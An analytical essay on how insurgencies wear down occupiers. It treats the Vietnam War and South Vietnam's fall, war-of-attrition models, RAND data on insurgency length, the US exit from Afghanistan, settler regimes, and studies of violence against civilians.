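In late January 1968 communist forces launched the Tet offensive, hoping to bring down the South Vietnamese government and set off a general uprising. They did neither, and about 30,000 of them died. The Viet Cong lost so many fighters that the North's regular army had to take over most of the large-scale fighting.

The offensive did more damage in Washington, where officials had been promising progress. American headquarters in Saigon had wanted low estimates of enemy strength to give an impression of success, according to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a study of the war's statistics. Headquarters counted about 56,000 North Vietnamese regulars in the South that January, but by July it admitted that there had been about 93,500.

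In February General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked Johnson to raise the force in Vietnam from 506,000 to about 732,000. Johnson sent only a small part of the increase. According to Mack, this was the first time the government had refused the military more troops, and it refused them even though the situation had worsened. On 31 March Johnson announced that he would not run for re-election, a decision Mack also attributes to Tet.

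The American role then shrank, as these figures from *The War in Numbers* show.

| Year | US troops in Vietnam at year's end | US combat deaths | South Vietnamese combat deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 184,300 | 1,369 | 11,243 |
| 1966 | 385,300 | 5,008 | 11,953 |
| 1967 | 485,600 | 9,377 | 12,716 |
| 1968 | 536,100 | 14,589 | 27,915 |
| 1969 | 475,200 | 9,414 | 21,833 |
| 1970 | 334,600 | 4,221 | 23,346 |
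| 1971 | 156,800 | 1,381 | 22,738 |
| 1972 | 24,200 | 300 | 39,587 |

Mack fairly calls Tet the turning point of the war, though Betts, in his reply to Mueller, prefers to talk of "bending points". After Tet the United States stopped raising its commitment and scaled down its ambitions, but it did not abandon them. American will did not collapse in 1968. Almost two-thirds of American combat deaths came in 1968 or later. Johnson promised in his March speech to reduce the fighting, yet in April American aircraft dropped 15,000 more tons of bombs on Indochina than in March, the largest monthly increase of his presidency.

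The United States had also limited its effort from the start, much as French voters had refused to pay higher taxes for Algeria. In July 1965 Johnson decided against a large call-up of reserves. His largest annual draft was about 382,000 men, in 1966, while President Truman had drafted about 552,000 in 1951 for the Korean War, from a smaller pool of young men. By early 1968 the army was struggling to keep its units in Vietnam at full strength, so Johnson could not have granted Wheeler's request without the mobilisation he had avoided for three years.

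President Richard Nixon took office in 1969 and began "Vietnamization", withdrawing American troops while building up South Vietnam's army to replace them. By 1971, annual American combat deaths had fallen to less than a tenth of the 1968 figure, but the withdrawal continued, so it was no longer a response to heavy losses.

In the spring of 1972, with American ground troops mostly gone, North Vietnam launched the Easter offensive, a conventional invasion of the South with 14 divisions, 26 independent regiments and 200 tanks. Nixon resumed bombing the North and mined Haiphong, its main port. The South's army stopped the offensive with American air support but could not drive the invaders out completely. Estimates of the communist dead range from 50,000 to almost 100,000.

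Both sides then compromised. In the Paris Peace Accords of 27 January 1973, the United States agreed to remove its forces within 60 days, and the North agreed to return American prisoners. The North had dropped its demand that the South's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, leave office, and the United States had dropped its demand that northern troops leave the South. The American concession turned out to matter far more. *No Peace in Indochina*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official history, describes how Thieu signed under great pressure, after Nixon threatened to go ahead without him. In return, Nixon privately promised to "respond with full force" if the North broke the agreement.

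The North moved several hundred tanks south within about two months. Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, wanted to bomb its supply routes. But Nixon was absorbed in the Watergate scandal and doubted the public would support more bombing, so he did very little. Senator Norris Cotton, a loyal Republican, said he would not authorise "one red cent" for further hostilities. In June Congress voted to cut off money for American combat anywhere in Indochina from 15 August 1973.

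### Why North Vietnam did not break first

Kissinger used to complain that North Vietnam could not be the only country without a breaking point. American officials had some good precedents for expecting one. Communist guerrillas in Greece, the Philippines and Malaya had eventually faded away. In Korea the communist side had settled for roughly the old border, and the Vietnamese communists had themselves accepted partition in 1954.

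Mueller's estimate of 500,000 to 600,000 communist battle deaths is well below the official American figure of about 951,000, which relied partly on body counts that officers often inflated. But bombs, shells and malaria killed many soldiers whose bodies nobody counted. In 1969, six years before the war ended, General Giap told an interviewer that an estimate of half a million dead was "quite exact".

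Mueller compared these losses with estimates for earlier wars.

| Side | War | Battle deaths as a share of pre-war population |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Chaco War, 1932–35 | 5.6% |
| Germany and the Soviet Union | Second World War | 4.4% each |
| France | First World War | 3.3% |
| Vietnamese communists | Vietnam War | 2.5–3% |
| Germany | First World War | 2.7% |
| Japan | Second World War | 1.4% |
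| China and North Korea combined | Korean War | under 0.2% |

Most of the countries that lost as much as the Vietnamese communists were fighting for their existence.

Mueller could only guess whether the breaking point was a little higher, at 4% or 5%, or close to extermination. Vietnam's government has since said that communist forces lost 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. *The War in Numbers* treats these as rough estimates, but the dead alone would be 5.5% of the 20 million people Mueller counted on the communist side. If the official figure is right, communist losses exceeded the lower of his two guesses.

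South Vietnam's army also suffered heavy losses. Its 220,000 battle deaths were about 2.2% of the roughly ten million southerners whom Mueller's population figures leave on the government's side. That is a larger share than Japan lost in the Second World War. American battle deaths in Vietnam were about 0.02% of the US population. Mueller did not calculate either percentage. So it is hard to argue that the South fell because its people would not fight.

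Mueller thought that protests in America encouraged the North's leaders, but that they would probably have continued the war anyway. He relied partly on interviews with communist prisoners, whose morale astonished the American researcher who studied them, and on journalists who visited the North. People talking to foreigners in a wartime dictatorship have reasons to sound resolute, but their behaviour matched what they said, since the army rebuilt itself after every disaster.

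North Vietnam's leaders were less united than they looked, though American analysts searched for splits among them and found none. *The Second Civil War, 1973–1975* (2024), by the historian George Veith, uses Vietnamese memoirs to show that some leaders wanted to put reconstruction first after the Paris accords. Giap had opposed the offensives of 1968 and 1972, but he supported a new one because the Americans had gone and he now thought his army was the stronger. In May 1973 the Politburo voted to return to war. Betts observes that the North changed its timing without ever changing its aims.

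### How South Vietnam fell

On paper, the South had the larger army in early 1973, with about 162,000 regular infantry, 288,000 men in support roles and 525,000 in local forces. The communists had about 148,000 combat troops in the South, only 25,000 of them Viet Cong guerrillas. But the South's commanders had to guard the whole country, while the North could choose where to attack. Mack had described this dilemma as a problem for foreign occupiers. Thieu made it worse by ordering his army to hold all its ground.

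The North used the next two years to prepare. Without American bombing, it could pave and widen the Ho Chi Minh Trail, its supply route through Laos and Cambodia. By January 1975, according to the Department of Defense's *The End of a Long War*, it had 200,000 fighters and 100,000 support personnel in the South, and 70,000 soldiers in reserve. The force had 17 divisions, 500 tanks and 500 artillery pieces.

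Meanwhile American aid was shrinking. Congress limited military aid to South Vietnam and Laos to $1.126 billion for the year ending in June 1974. The administration asked for $1.45 billion for the following year and got $700 million. Veith calculates that only about $500 million of this reached the South Vietnamese after American operating costs. By December 1974 their army was using ground ammunition at half the rate it had before the ceasefire, although the fighting was almost as frequent and intense.

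It is unclear whether the North faced similar cuts. Veith writes that Soviet and Chinese aid also fell, to about 725,000 tons over three years, mostly small arms and food. The Department of Defense reports that the communist bloc sent 2.8 million tons of goods in 1973 alone, 50 percent more than in 1972, and even more in 1974. The larger figures probably include civilian goods, but either way the North had enough for a major offensive.

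The South's soldiers were also going hungry. Inflation cut the buying power of their pay by a third between March 1972 and February 1974. In a survey of 6,600 servicemen that summer, more than 90% said their pay and allowances did not cover food, clothing and shelter for their families. Many took second jobs and were unavailable for duty. Corruption was an older problem. Some commanders listed soldiers who did not exist and kept their pay, and Americans estimated that these "ghosts" made up 10% to 20% of the army.

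In early January 1975 the North captured Phuoc Long, a remote province near the Cambodian border, and waited to see what the Americans would do, but the United States did not respond. Nixon's successor, President Gerald Ford, said publicly that the United States would not fight in Vietnam again. According to the Office of Air Force History, the US Air Force still had plans for retaliation, and the South Vietnamese kept hoping it would return.

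On 10 March the North attacked Ban Me Thuot, a town in the central highlands, and took it within about a day. Thieu then reversed his policy of holding everything and ordered a withdrawal from most of the highlands. He told almost nobody in advance, partly because he feared a coup. Soldiers, their families and other civilians fled down a ruined road under attack, and only about 20,000 of 60,000 regular troops reached the coast. Panic spread north to Da Nang, which fell at the end of March without a fight. The historian Moïse writes that enough units had broken to make a coherent defence impossible.

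Some South Vietnamese units still fought well. At Xuan Loc, about 40 miles from Saigon, a single division held off three North Vietnamese divisions for ten days in April and inflicted heavy casualties. By then the North was assembling almost 300,000 soldiers around the capital. Jespersen's *Kissinger, Ford, and Congress* notes that the speed of the collapse surprised even the North's planners, who had aimed to win in 1976.

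### Could the South have survived?

Many American soldiers came home believing that they had won the fighting, and *On Strategy* (Summers, 1982) developed that belief into a theory. Summers, a US Army colonel, recalled telling a North Vietnamese colonel in 1975 that the North Vietnamese had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield. The North Vietnamese colonel replied that this might be so, but it was also irrelevant. Summers blamed American strategy. He argued that the army had worn itself out chasing guerrillas when it should have shielded the South from the North's regular forces, which he considered the real threat.

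How the war ended supports part of this. According to an essay on the soldier's view of the war in The Wilson Quarterly, American and South Vietnamese forces had decimated the Viet Cong after Tet, and the communists won only later with an armoured assault. Summers's remedy is more doubtful, because a shield would have had to stay in place as long as the North was willing to keep attacking, and Ho Chi Minh had talked about fighting for 20 years. Clemis (2025), in *The Enduring Lessons of Vietnam*, draws almost the opposite lesson and blames the defeat on putting military victory ahead of other kinds of national power.

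The military historian Lewis Sorley goes further than Summers. In *A Better War* (1999), he argues that General Creighton Abrams, who replaced Westmoreland in 1968, had essentially won the war by late 1970 through his focus on protecting the population. In his view, Congress then threw the victory away by abandoning an ally.

Sorley has some good evidence. American officials rated every hamlet in the South on security and public services. The share they considered reasonably secure rose from 45% in January 1968 to 81% two years later. Officers had career reasons to report good ratings, and fewer than 4% of hamlets reached the top category, but the improvement was real. Betts, who is no admirer of the war, thinks it is only a slight exaggeration to say that the Americans and the South had won the counterinsurgency. In 1972 the South's army survived a huge invasion with American air support.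 The differences in 1975 were that the United States sent no bombers and ammunition was short.

Other writers think the South was doomed because its government was so weak. Naked Capitalism's *Rewriting the History of the Vietnam War* (2018) argues that two decades of American involvement and half a million troops never changed this. Betts calls the success against the guerrillas "hollow", because the Saigon government never won the loyalty of people who had turned against the Viet Cong. Bombing the North had not stopped infiltration into the South either. A memoir by Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, quoted by the US-Vietnam Research Center, puts infiltration at 35,000 men in 1965 and as many as 90,000 in 1967, as the bombing intensified.

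More money in the last weeks would not have saved South Vietnam. General Frederick Weyand, whom Ford sent to assess the situation, recommended another $722 million but rated the South's chances as "marginal at best". More aid in 1974 might have helped considerably. Veith thinks the aid cuts, the bad economy and the North's violations of the accords together forced Thieu into the position where he made his fatal mistakes. That explanation seems more convincing than blaming Congress alone, since Thieu's secret retreat destroyed an army that still had men and weapons.

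Nobody has shown how the South could have survived unless American help lasted as long as the North's determination. In August 1973 the new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, hoped the South might last another five to ten years. In July 1974 officials at a high-level meeting discussed how to keep it alive, but not whether the aid would ever end. The victory Sorley describes therefore depended on Americans being willing to pay, and perhaps to bomb, indefinitely. Mack's theory explains why they were unwilling, and Sorley's view that they should have been willing doesn't contradict it.

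The aid votes fit Mack's theory better than an explanation based on casualties alone. American troops had left and hardly any Americans were dying, but aid still had to compete with other uses for the money. In early 1975, 82 members of Congress wrote to Ford that more aid was not in the national interest, especially with inflation, recession and high unemployment at home.

### Why exhausting the Americans was not enough

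Mack published his article in January 1975, the month Phuoc Long fell, so he was explaining why the United States had left, not how Saigon would fall. His theory explains the American withdrawal well, and it helps explain why American bombers did not return and why aid was reduced. Summers and others who stress the conventional invasion are right that the North's regular army defeated the South's in 1975.

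The North needed both to exhaust American will and to defeat the South conventionally. Its regular army failed to conquer the South in 1972, when American aircraft could still support the South. After the aircraft had gone, the North still needed that army because the Viet Cong were far too weak to take Saigon themselves. They had failed to start an uprising in 1968, when they were much stronger. In 1973 their 25,000 guerrillas faced more than half a million men in the South's local forces alone. The war ended roughly as Mao had said a protracted war should, with regular troops winning battles.

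The mujahideen also outlasted a superpower, but they had nothing like the North's tanks and divisions. Najibullah's government, still supplied by Moscow, held out against them for three years after Soviet troops left.

Guerrillas might have won in Vietnam without a conventional invasion. In early 1965, when the Viet Cong were still doing most of the fighting, American officials thought the Saigon government was close to defeat. If the United States had stayed out, the government might well have fallen. But American intervention gave it eight more years and a much bigger army. When the Americans left, it had about a million men under arms, at least on paper, and the communists still had to defeat them.

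## Does time favour the insurgent?

*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) examined 89 insurgencies and found that, if anything, governments do slightly better as a war goes on. People who write about guerrilla warfare often assume that time favours the insurgent. David Galula, a French officer whose 1964 book on counterinsurgency is still a standard text, thought that insurgents could accept a long war and governments should not, because fighting costs the insurgents so much less. Abraham Guillén, a theorist of urban guerrilla warfare, claimed only that whichever side endures longest will win.

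That result is surprising given Algeria, Vietnam and the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. A simple model of endurance helps explain how it can be consistent with those wars.

### A contest to quit last

The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the war of attrition model in the 1970s to explain contests between animals. In the model, two sides want the same prize and neither can destroy the other. Each suffers losses for every year it keeps fighting, and the first to quit loses the prize.

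Suppose a side values the prize at V and loses c for each year it fights. If it wins after V/c years, its losses equal the value of the prize, so that is the longest war it would agree to fight if it knew the length in advance.

| | Value of the prize (V) | Cost per year (c) | Endurance (V/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupier | 20 | 2 | 10 years |
| Insurgents | 90 | 3 | 30 years |

The insurgents in this example suffer more each year than the occupier but can still last three times as long, because they care much more about the result. This is Rosen's idea of cost tolerance applied to how long each side can last. The two sides don't need to measure value in the same units, since each compares the value of winning only with its own losses.

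If they fight it out, the occupier leaves after ten years, having lost 20 and gained nothing. The insurgents lose 30 but win a prize worth 90. An occupier that knew all four numbers at the start would foresee its defeat and leave on the first day, avoiding the loss of 20. A war that lasts ten years therefore suggests that at least one side did not know how long the other would hold out.

In war-of-attrition models, even when both sides know everything, the insurgents might quit at once if they are convinced that the occupier will never leave. The models also have solutions in which both sides fight for a while and quit at random. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Kwon, 2021) shows that these random solutions disappear if the sides' fortunes fluctuate during the war and they would get different payoffs from quitting. That makes it harder to explain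 a long war without some uncertainty.

When each side is unsure how determined the other is, fighting is a way to find out. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, describe each side as screening the other by refusing to concede. Less determined opponents quit early, so one still fighting after five years is probably determined.

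At any moment, another year of fighting is worthwhile only if

chance that the enemy quits this year × V > c

In the example, that chance has to be above 2/20, or 10%, for the occupier, but only above 3/90, or about 3%, for the insurgents. Money already spent and soldiers already dead do not affect these thresholds. An occupier may reasonably keep fighting in year 15 if it thinks the insurgents are close to giving up, or leave in year three if it decides that they never will.

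The values and costs still don't determine who wins. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero prove that the model has a range of solutions, which differ in how aggressively each side plays or how likely one side is to concede immediately. They cite a 2025 paper in which Myatt gets a single solution by adding a deadline. As the deadline moves further away, the side that looks weaker concedes at once. Each side therefore has good reason to look willing to fight forever, as Ho Chi Minh did when he talked about fighting for 20 years.

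The variant in Asako's *One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition* is closer to a real occupation because only one side can be crushed. The invulnerable side may still give up, and it does so sooner when fighting brings its opponent heavier losses, presumably because an opponent who keeps fighting despite such losses must be confident of surviving.

### How long insurgencies last

Of the 89 insurgencies Connable and Libicki studied, the government won 28, the insurgents won 26 and 19 had mixed results. The other 16 were unfinished when the researchers collected their data in 2006. The median length was ten years. We can sort the finished cases by length using their figures for how many insurgencies were still active after a given number of years.

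| Length of insurgency | Government won | Insurgents won | Mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| 10 to 20 years | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Over 20 years | 7 | 3 | 2 |

In wars that ended within 20 years, governments and insurgents won about equally often. The government's advantage comes from the ten longer wars with a clear winner, and it would disappear if two of those had gone the other way. Connable and Libicki themselves call the relationship between time and outcome weak. Their evidence is good enough to reject the idea that insurgents win merely by surviving, but it doesn't show that governments should welcome a long war.

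*Paths to Victory* (2013), a later RAND study by Christopher Paul and colleagues, covers 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010. The median length was 118 months, again almost ten years. Governments took longer to win (132 months) than to lose (95 months).

Part of that gap arises because the two sides lose differently. A losing government tends to collapse quickly, because officials and officers rush to change sides. Beaten insurgents fade away slowly, and a few may go on planting bombs for years after they have lost any chance of winning. So if two wars turned decisively after the same number of years, the one the government won could still look several years longer.

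Governments can also recover from a bad start. Of the 29 that won, 20 had been losing at the end of at least one earlier phase of the war. But after a government's good practices began to outnumber its bad ones, by RAND's count, the war typically lasted nearly six more years. That is longer than an American presidential term, so a president who finds a method that works may leave office before the war ends.

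### The insurgencies nobody counts

Most attempted insurgencies end too early to appear in datasets such as RAND's. In *Lies, damned lies and counterinsurgency* (Armed Forces Journal, 2008), US Army captain Robert Chamberlain criticised a popular statistic, drawn from a study of 63 conflicts, that insurgencies last ten years on average and succeed about 40% of the time. He compared the method to estimating the damage from house fires by riding along with the fire brigade, which never sees the small fires that people put out themselves.

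Suppose 100 groups take up arms and the police crush 60 of them within months, before anyone calls the fighting a war. If 16 of the remaining 40 win, researchers who study only those 40 will report a success rate of 40%, although only 16% of all the groups won. The 40% rate applies to a movement that has already survived its early years, and the 16% rate applies to one that is thinking about starting.

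The real difference may be even larger. Chamberlain cites a study by Timothy Wickham-Crowley of 25 revolutionary movements in Latin America between 1956 and 1990, including small ones. Only two took power. Some of the wars lasted decades, but in more of them the state crushed the rebels in about three years, often in months. Latin American governments were not foreign occupiers, so these odds don't transfer directly to a war like Algeria's.

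Survivorship bias also makes endurance look more powerful than it is. Insurgents who are still fighting after ten years usually have an advantage that the others lacked, such as a safe border or a generous foreign sponsor, and that advantage may win the war. Among Connable and Libicki's decided cases, insurgents whose neighbours willingly gave them sanctuary won 20 and lost 12, while those with no sanctuary won 3 and lost 13.

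### Governments that can go home

Rulers fighting at home have far more to lose than an occupier, so their V is much higher. V/c may differ by decades between the two, so their average is a poor estimate for either.

The RAND figures mostly cover governments fighting insurgents in their own countries. Connable and Libicki found significant outside intervention on the government's side in only 30 of their 89 cases. Governments with foreign troops or air support did no better than those without help, and the study describes impatience as endemic among outside sponsors. *Paths to Victory* also finds that governments with foreign forces won almost as often as others. But its main analysis leaves out wars whose outcomes it attributes to the end of colonialism or apartheid, including those in Algeria, Indochina and Portugal's African colonies. Leaving them out makes sense in a study meant to advise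 soldiers on which methods work, but it removes many of the wars in which an occupier gave up, so the study can't tell us much about how long occupiers last.

Bennett and Stam (1998), in *The Declining Advantages of Democracy*, looked at time and political will more directly by studying wars between states from 1816 to 1990. They found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to win at first, but that after about 18 months the advantage passed to autocracies, and democracies became far more likely to quit or settle for a draw or a defeat.

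Democracies won 20 of their 26 short wars against other states and three of the seven that lasted 18 months or more. This looks like good evidence for Mack, but seven wars is a small sample. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) notes a selection effect. If democracies mostly start wars they expect to win quickly, their long wars are largely the ones they misjudged, and they might have lost those even with a patient public. Lyall's work on insurgencies found no such difference.

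### Twenty years in Afghanistan

The American war in Afghanistan lasted twice as long as the typical insurgency. The United States invaded in October 2001 because the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country, had sheltered al-Qaeda, which carried out the attacks of 11 September. The United States and its Afghan allies overthrew the Taliban in about two months.

The surviving Taliban retreated to Pakistan, as the mujahideen had done in the 1980s, and regrouped around the city of Quetta and in the tribal areas along the border. By 2006 they were strong enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan. Their leaders ran the war from Pakistan. When American forces killed or captured a commander, the Taliban quickly found another.

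Some analysts foresaw trouble in Afghanistan. RAND's *Improving U.S. Counterinsurgency Operations*, which drew on interviews in the region between 2004 and 2008, linked the results of past insurgencies to two main factors: local support for the government and outside support for the insurgents, including sanctuary. In 2010, Connable and Libicki listed the Taliban's advantages. It had a willing host across the border, fought in one of the poorest and most rural places in the world, and faced a government that was democratic mainly in name. Governments of that kind had won only one of seven decided cases. All of these odds favoured the Taliban, though Connable and Libicki warned against simply combining them.

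In December 2009 President Barack Obama announced that he would send another 30,000 troops to Afghanistan and start bringing them home in July 2011. He set the date to reassure Americans and put pressure on the Afghan government. But announcing a date in a war of attrition also gives the enemy an idea of how long it has to wait. American troop numbers reached about 100,000, and roughly 500 Americans died in 2010, more than in any other year of the war.

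After that the United States greatly reduced its own losses by handing most of the fighting to Afghan forces. From 2015 to 2020, about two dozen Americans or fewer died each year. President Ashraf Ghani said in January 2019 that more than 45,000 members of the Afghan security forces had died since he took office in 2014. Over the whole war, about 2,400 Americans died, while the Taliban and other insurgents probably lost more than 50,000 fighters, and the Afghan army and police lost even more.

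On 29 February 2020, the Trump administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha. The United States promised to withdraw within 14 months. The Taliban promised to stop al-Qaeda and others from using Afghanistan to threaten the United States, and to begin talks with other Afghans. The Afghan government was not a party to the deal, but the United States pressed it to release up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners. As in Paris in 1973, the stronger power negotiated its own exit and left the main question, who would rule, for later.

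The Taliban then largely stopped attacking Americans but kept attacking Afghan forces. No American died in combat for almost 18 months. President Joe Biden, who inherited about 2,500 troops, announced in April 2021 that they would all leave by September.

The United States had spent more than $80 billion on the Afghan security forces, which had about 300,000 members on paper. Many of these were "ghosts" who did not exist, as in South Vietnam's army. The real members depended on American air power and on foreign contractors to maintain their aircraft. The Taliban captured its first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August, before the last American troops had left. Many units surrendered under local deals, often without a fight.

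The collapse is easier to understand in terms of the war of attrition. Afghan soldiers had accepted enormous losses for years, while American support let them hope that the government would survive. The Doha agreement and Biden's announcement removed much of that hope, and few people are willing to die for a government they expect to fall. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction later identified the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors as the single most important cause.

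*Paths to Victory* found that, in the cases it studied, no foreign army saved a government that was not itself committed to winning. Afghan politicians had shown this weakness for years by stealing soldiers' pay and supplies. Najibullah's government had lasted longer without foreign troops, helped by Soviet supplies and badly divided enemies.

### What ran out?

The United States did not run out of soldiers or money in Afghanistan, and its losses can't explain when it left, because by the time of the Doha agreement they had fallen to about a twentieth of their 2010 level. In 2021 polls, most Americans favoured leaving, but few had marched or voted over the war, and a president who wanted to stay could probably have stayed.

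In the simple version of the model, cutting costs should have made the Americans more patient. If the occupier in the example reduces its yearly cost from 2 to 0.2, it can endure for 100 years instead of 10, and a 1% yearly chance that the insurgents will quit is enough to justify staying. But if its leaders think the chance is almost zero, the war is not worth fighting even at the lower cost. Biden argued in April 2021 that the United States could not keep extending its presence in the hope of creating ideal conditions for withdrawal. Like Gorbachev, he had stopped believing that more time would produce a government able to survive on its own.

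The war had also become less important to the United States. American forces had killed Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, in 2011, and Biden wanted to concentrate on competition with China and recovery from the pandemic. Mack's theory fits well here because other goals took priority over the war, although there was little of the bitter division at home that he expected.

Supporters of staying have a serious objection to the model, in which the prize comes only at the end. They argue that American troops were achieving something every year by keeping the Taliban out of Kabul, so it was reasonable to keep a few thousand of them there even if the Taliban never quit. Biden replied that the lull in attacks on Americans depended on the Doha agreement, and that the Taliban would start killing Americans again if the troops stayed past its deadline.

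He was probably right about the Taliban, but American deaths had already been low for five years before the agreement. The better argument for leaving is that most of the casualties were Afghan. The Afghan army was losing thousands of men a year and the Taliban was gradually taking more of the countryside, so the stalemate might not have lasted without many more American troops. It is impossible to know how much longer it could have held.

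## When does exhausting the occupier fail?

Exhausting an occupier can fail when its rulers have no other country to go back to. The United States could lose in Afghanistan and carry on much as before because Americans had their own country to return to. The strategy can also fail when the occupier could leave but will kill or imprison so many people that the insurgents give up first, when it wants only the land and doesn't care whether anyone there obeys, or when it wins before the war has done it much harm.

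### Rulers with nowhere to go

Mack thought settlers were an empire's least reliable supporters. They are extremely loyal to the home country until it seems ready to hand their colony to the local majority, and then they turn on it. Algeria's settlers tried to break away and failed, but Rhodesia's succeeded in 1965, when Ian Smith's government declared independence from Britain to avoid majority rule and Britain sent no troops. After such a break, the war is total for both sides. Mack expected settlers to be a more formidable enemy for the insurgents than the far stronger power they had left, because almost nothing would restrain their use of force.

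He named three such regimes, Rhodesia, South Africa and Israel, and called the task of bringing them down "extremely onerous". Rhodesia and South Africa had both handed over power within twenty years of his article.

Rhodesia's forces fought with very little restraint. They moved hundreds of thousands of black villagers behind fences, and in August 1976 they killed more than a thousand people in a single raid on a camp in Mozambique. But about 275,000 whites were trying to rule some six million black Rhodesians, and they ran short of men. By the end of the 1970s the government was calling up white men in their fifties, which took farmers and managers away from the economy that paid for the war. From 1976 more whites left each year than arrived.

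Rhodesia also lost control of its borders. Scholtz, who compares five insurgencies in southern Africa, argues that a government's chances improve if it can confine the insurgents to a smaller area. Portugal's withdrawal from Mozambique in 1975 instead gave Rhodesia's insurgents a sanctuary along about 1,200 kilometres of border. South Africa, Rhodesia's main remaining supplier, wanted a settlement and held back fuel and ammunition in 1976. That September, Smith accepted majority rule in principle. He tried to arrange it with moderate black leaders, but the war and the sanctions continued. After talks in London and an election, Robert Mugabe's party took power in 1980.

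Whites made up about one in seven South Africans, but the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule, never seriously threatened their much stronger army. The ANC's supporters could do more damage as workers, because the mines, factories and farms depended on black labour. In the mid-1980s, strikes, boycotts and revolts in the black townships made parts of the country almost ungovernable. Foreign banks stopped renewing loans in 1985, and the US Congress imposed sanctions the next year. Then communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, which made the Soviet-backed ANC look less dangerous. President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990, 69% of white voters backed the negotiations in a 1992 referendum, and the ANC won the first election open to all adults in 1994. Historians disagree about which pressure mattered most, but few would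 say it was the guerrillas' military operations.

Mack's idea of a survival stake conflates several things that settlers could lose. Whites in Rhodesia and South Africa could give up their monopoly on power without losing their lives or, in most cases, their homes. Rhodesia's settlement protected white farmers' land from compulsory purchase for ten years. South Africa's settlement gave de Klerk's party a share in the first government and protected civil servants' jobs. Individual settlers could also emigrate. In Mozambique, Mack notes, talk of a settler breakaway disappeared as the whites left.

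A settler regime is harder to exhaust than an occupier that can withdraw to a home country, but it can give way if it depends on other people's labour or money and can lose without being destroyed. South Africa's whites might well have fought on if the ANC had promised to expel them.

### Occupiers who do not hold back

Arreguín-Toft argues that guerrillas rely on some restraint by the enemy, because their families are within its reach. An enemy without restraint may kill everyone the guerrillas are fighting for.

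Attackers have often shown little restraint. *Civilized Barbarism*, a study of 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, finds that three-quarters of the states fighting them targeted civilians, compared with a third of states fighting other states. Mack therefore overstates the contrast between restrained home governments and unrestrained settlers.

Arreguín-Toft's example of barbarism defeating guerrillas is the Murid War (1830–59), in which Russia conquered Muslim peoples of the Caucasus. Chechen fighters ambushed Russian columns in thick beech forest and vanished before the Russians could respond. The Russians eventually cut down enough forest to bring up heavy artillery and destroy the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed.

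This is an odd choice, because he describes an attack on trees and fortresses more than on civilians. He does count destroying the natural environment as a violation of the laws of war, but the earliest treaty he cites dates from 1899, after the war had ended. A footnote in the same article lists the Murid War among wars that ended through conciliation, such as bribes, amnesties or power sharing. The war is better evidence that guerrillas can lose a sanctuary they have relied on for decades.

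The South African War (1899–1902) is a much clearer case. British troops burned the farms that supplied Boer guerrillas with food and information, and put the families in camps. They also divided the country with barbed wire and thousands of small forts. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, an Italian collection on war and civilians, about 28,000 white civilians died in the camps, 80% of them aged sixteen or under. At least 23,000 black civilians died too. The camps were filthy and short of food and medicine, though the British had not set out to kill the people held there.

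Burning the farms cut off the guerrillas' supplies, and the camps frightened them. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* reports that even rumours about their families made Boer fighters think seriously about whether to go on. Securing Europe, a research project on the nineteenth century, attributes the Boer leaders' decision to sue for peace to their losses and to shortages of food and ammunition. Opposition grew in Britain, as Mack's theory predicts, and forced the army to improve the camps in late 1901, but it did not save the Boer republics.

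### When violence against civilians works

*Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (Downes, 2007) is the most direct study of this question, and uses the South African War to work out when indiscriminate violence can defeat an insurgency. Pischedda (2010), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Counterguerrilla Mass Killing*, summarises Downes's answer as three conditions: the insurgents draw on a small population, fight in a small area, and have neither a sanctuary nor outside supplies.

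The Boers certainly had a small population. Securing Europe counts 25,000 camp deaths and estimates that these were up to 15% of all Boers, which implies a population of around 170,000. They also had no outside supplies. But the area of fighting was not obviously small, since the two republics together were larger than modern Germany. The forts and wire may have made it smaller in practice.

The conditions help explain why the Soviet war in Afghanistan turned out differently. Enormous civilian losses did not break the mujahideen, who had a large country to hide in and a sanctuary in Pakistan.

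Pischedda studied Sudan's second civil war (1983–2005), in which the government killed civilians on a huge scale in its fight against southern rebels. The war caused two million deaths and displaced over four million people. The rebels advanced quickly when neighbouring countries gave them military support, and the government gained the advantage when they lost that support. Because southern Sudan is very large, this pattern suggests that outside supply matters more than the size of the battlefield. The government finally conceded the south a substantial share of power and revenue.

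Most researchers still expect indiscriminate violence to backfire, and Pischedda sets out the reasoning of one of them, Stathis Kalyvas. If soldiers shell a village whether or not its people co-operate, co-operating doesn't make them safer. Joining the rebels may, and it also offers revenge. Selective violence, which punishes individuals for what they have done, deters people better, but it requires good information about who did what. Indiscriminate violence can still work when the rebels are too weak to protect anyone, because people may then submit to the government even if they hate it.

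Two American programmes in Vietnam, both of which Arreguín-Toft classes as mild barbarism, illustrate the difference. The Strategic Hamlets programme forced whole villages into fortified settlements, where corrupt officials often stole the supplies, and many villagers began to support the Viet Cong. The Phoenix programme used intelligence to find and kill Viet Cong leaders. A Vietnamese foreign minister later admitted that it had "wiped out many of our bases". The selective programme worked far better, though many observers doubted its legitimacy.

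Collective punishment doesn't always provoke a backlash. Lyall (2009) cites a review listing at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which it led to more insurgent violence. In Chechnya, however, he found that deadlier and more destructive state attacks did not lead to more insurgent attacks, and by some measures led to fewer. This doesn't show that Chechens had accepted Russian rule, because people can stop fighting out of fear.

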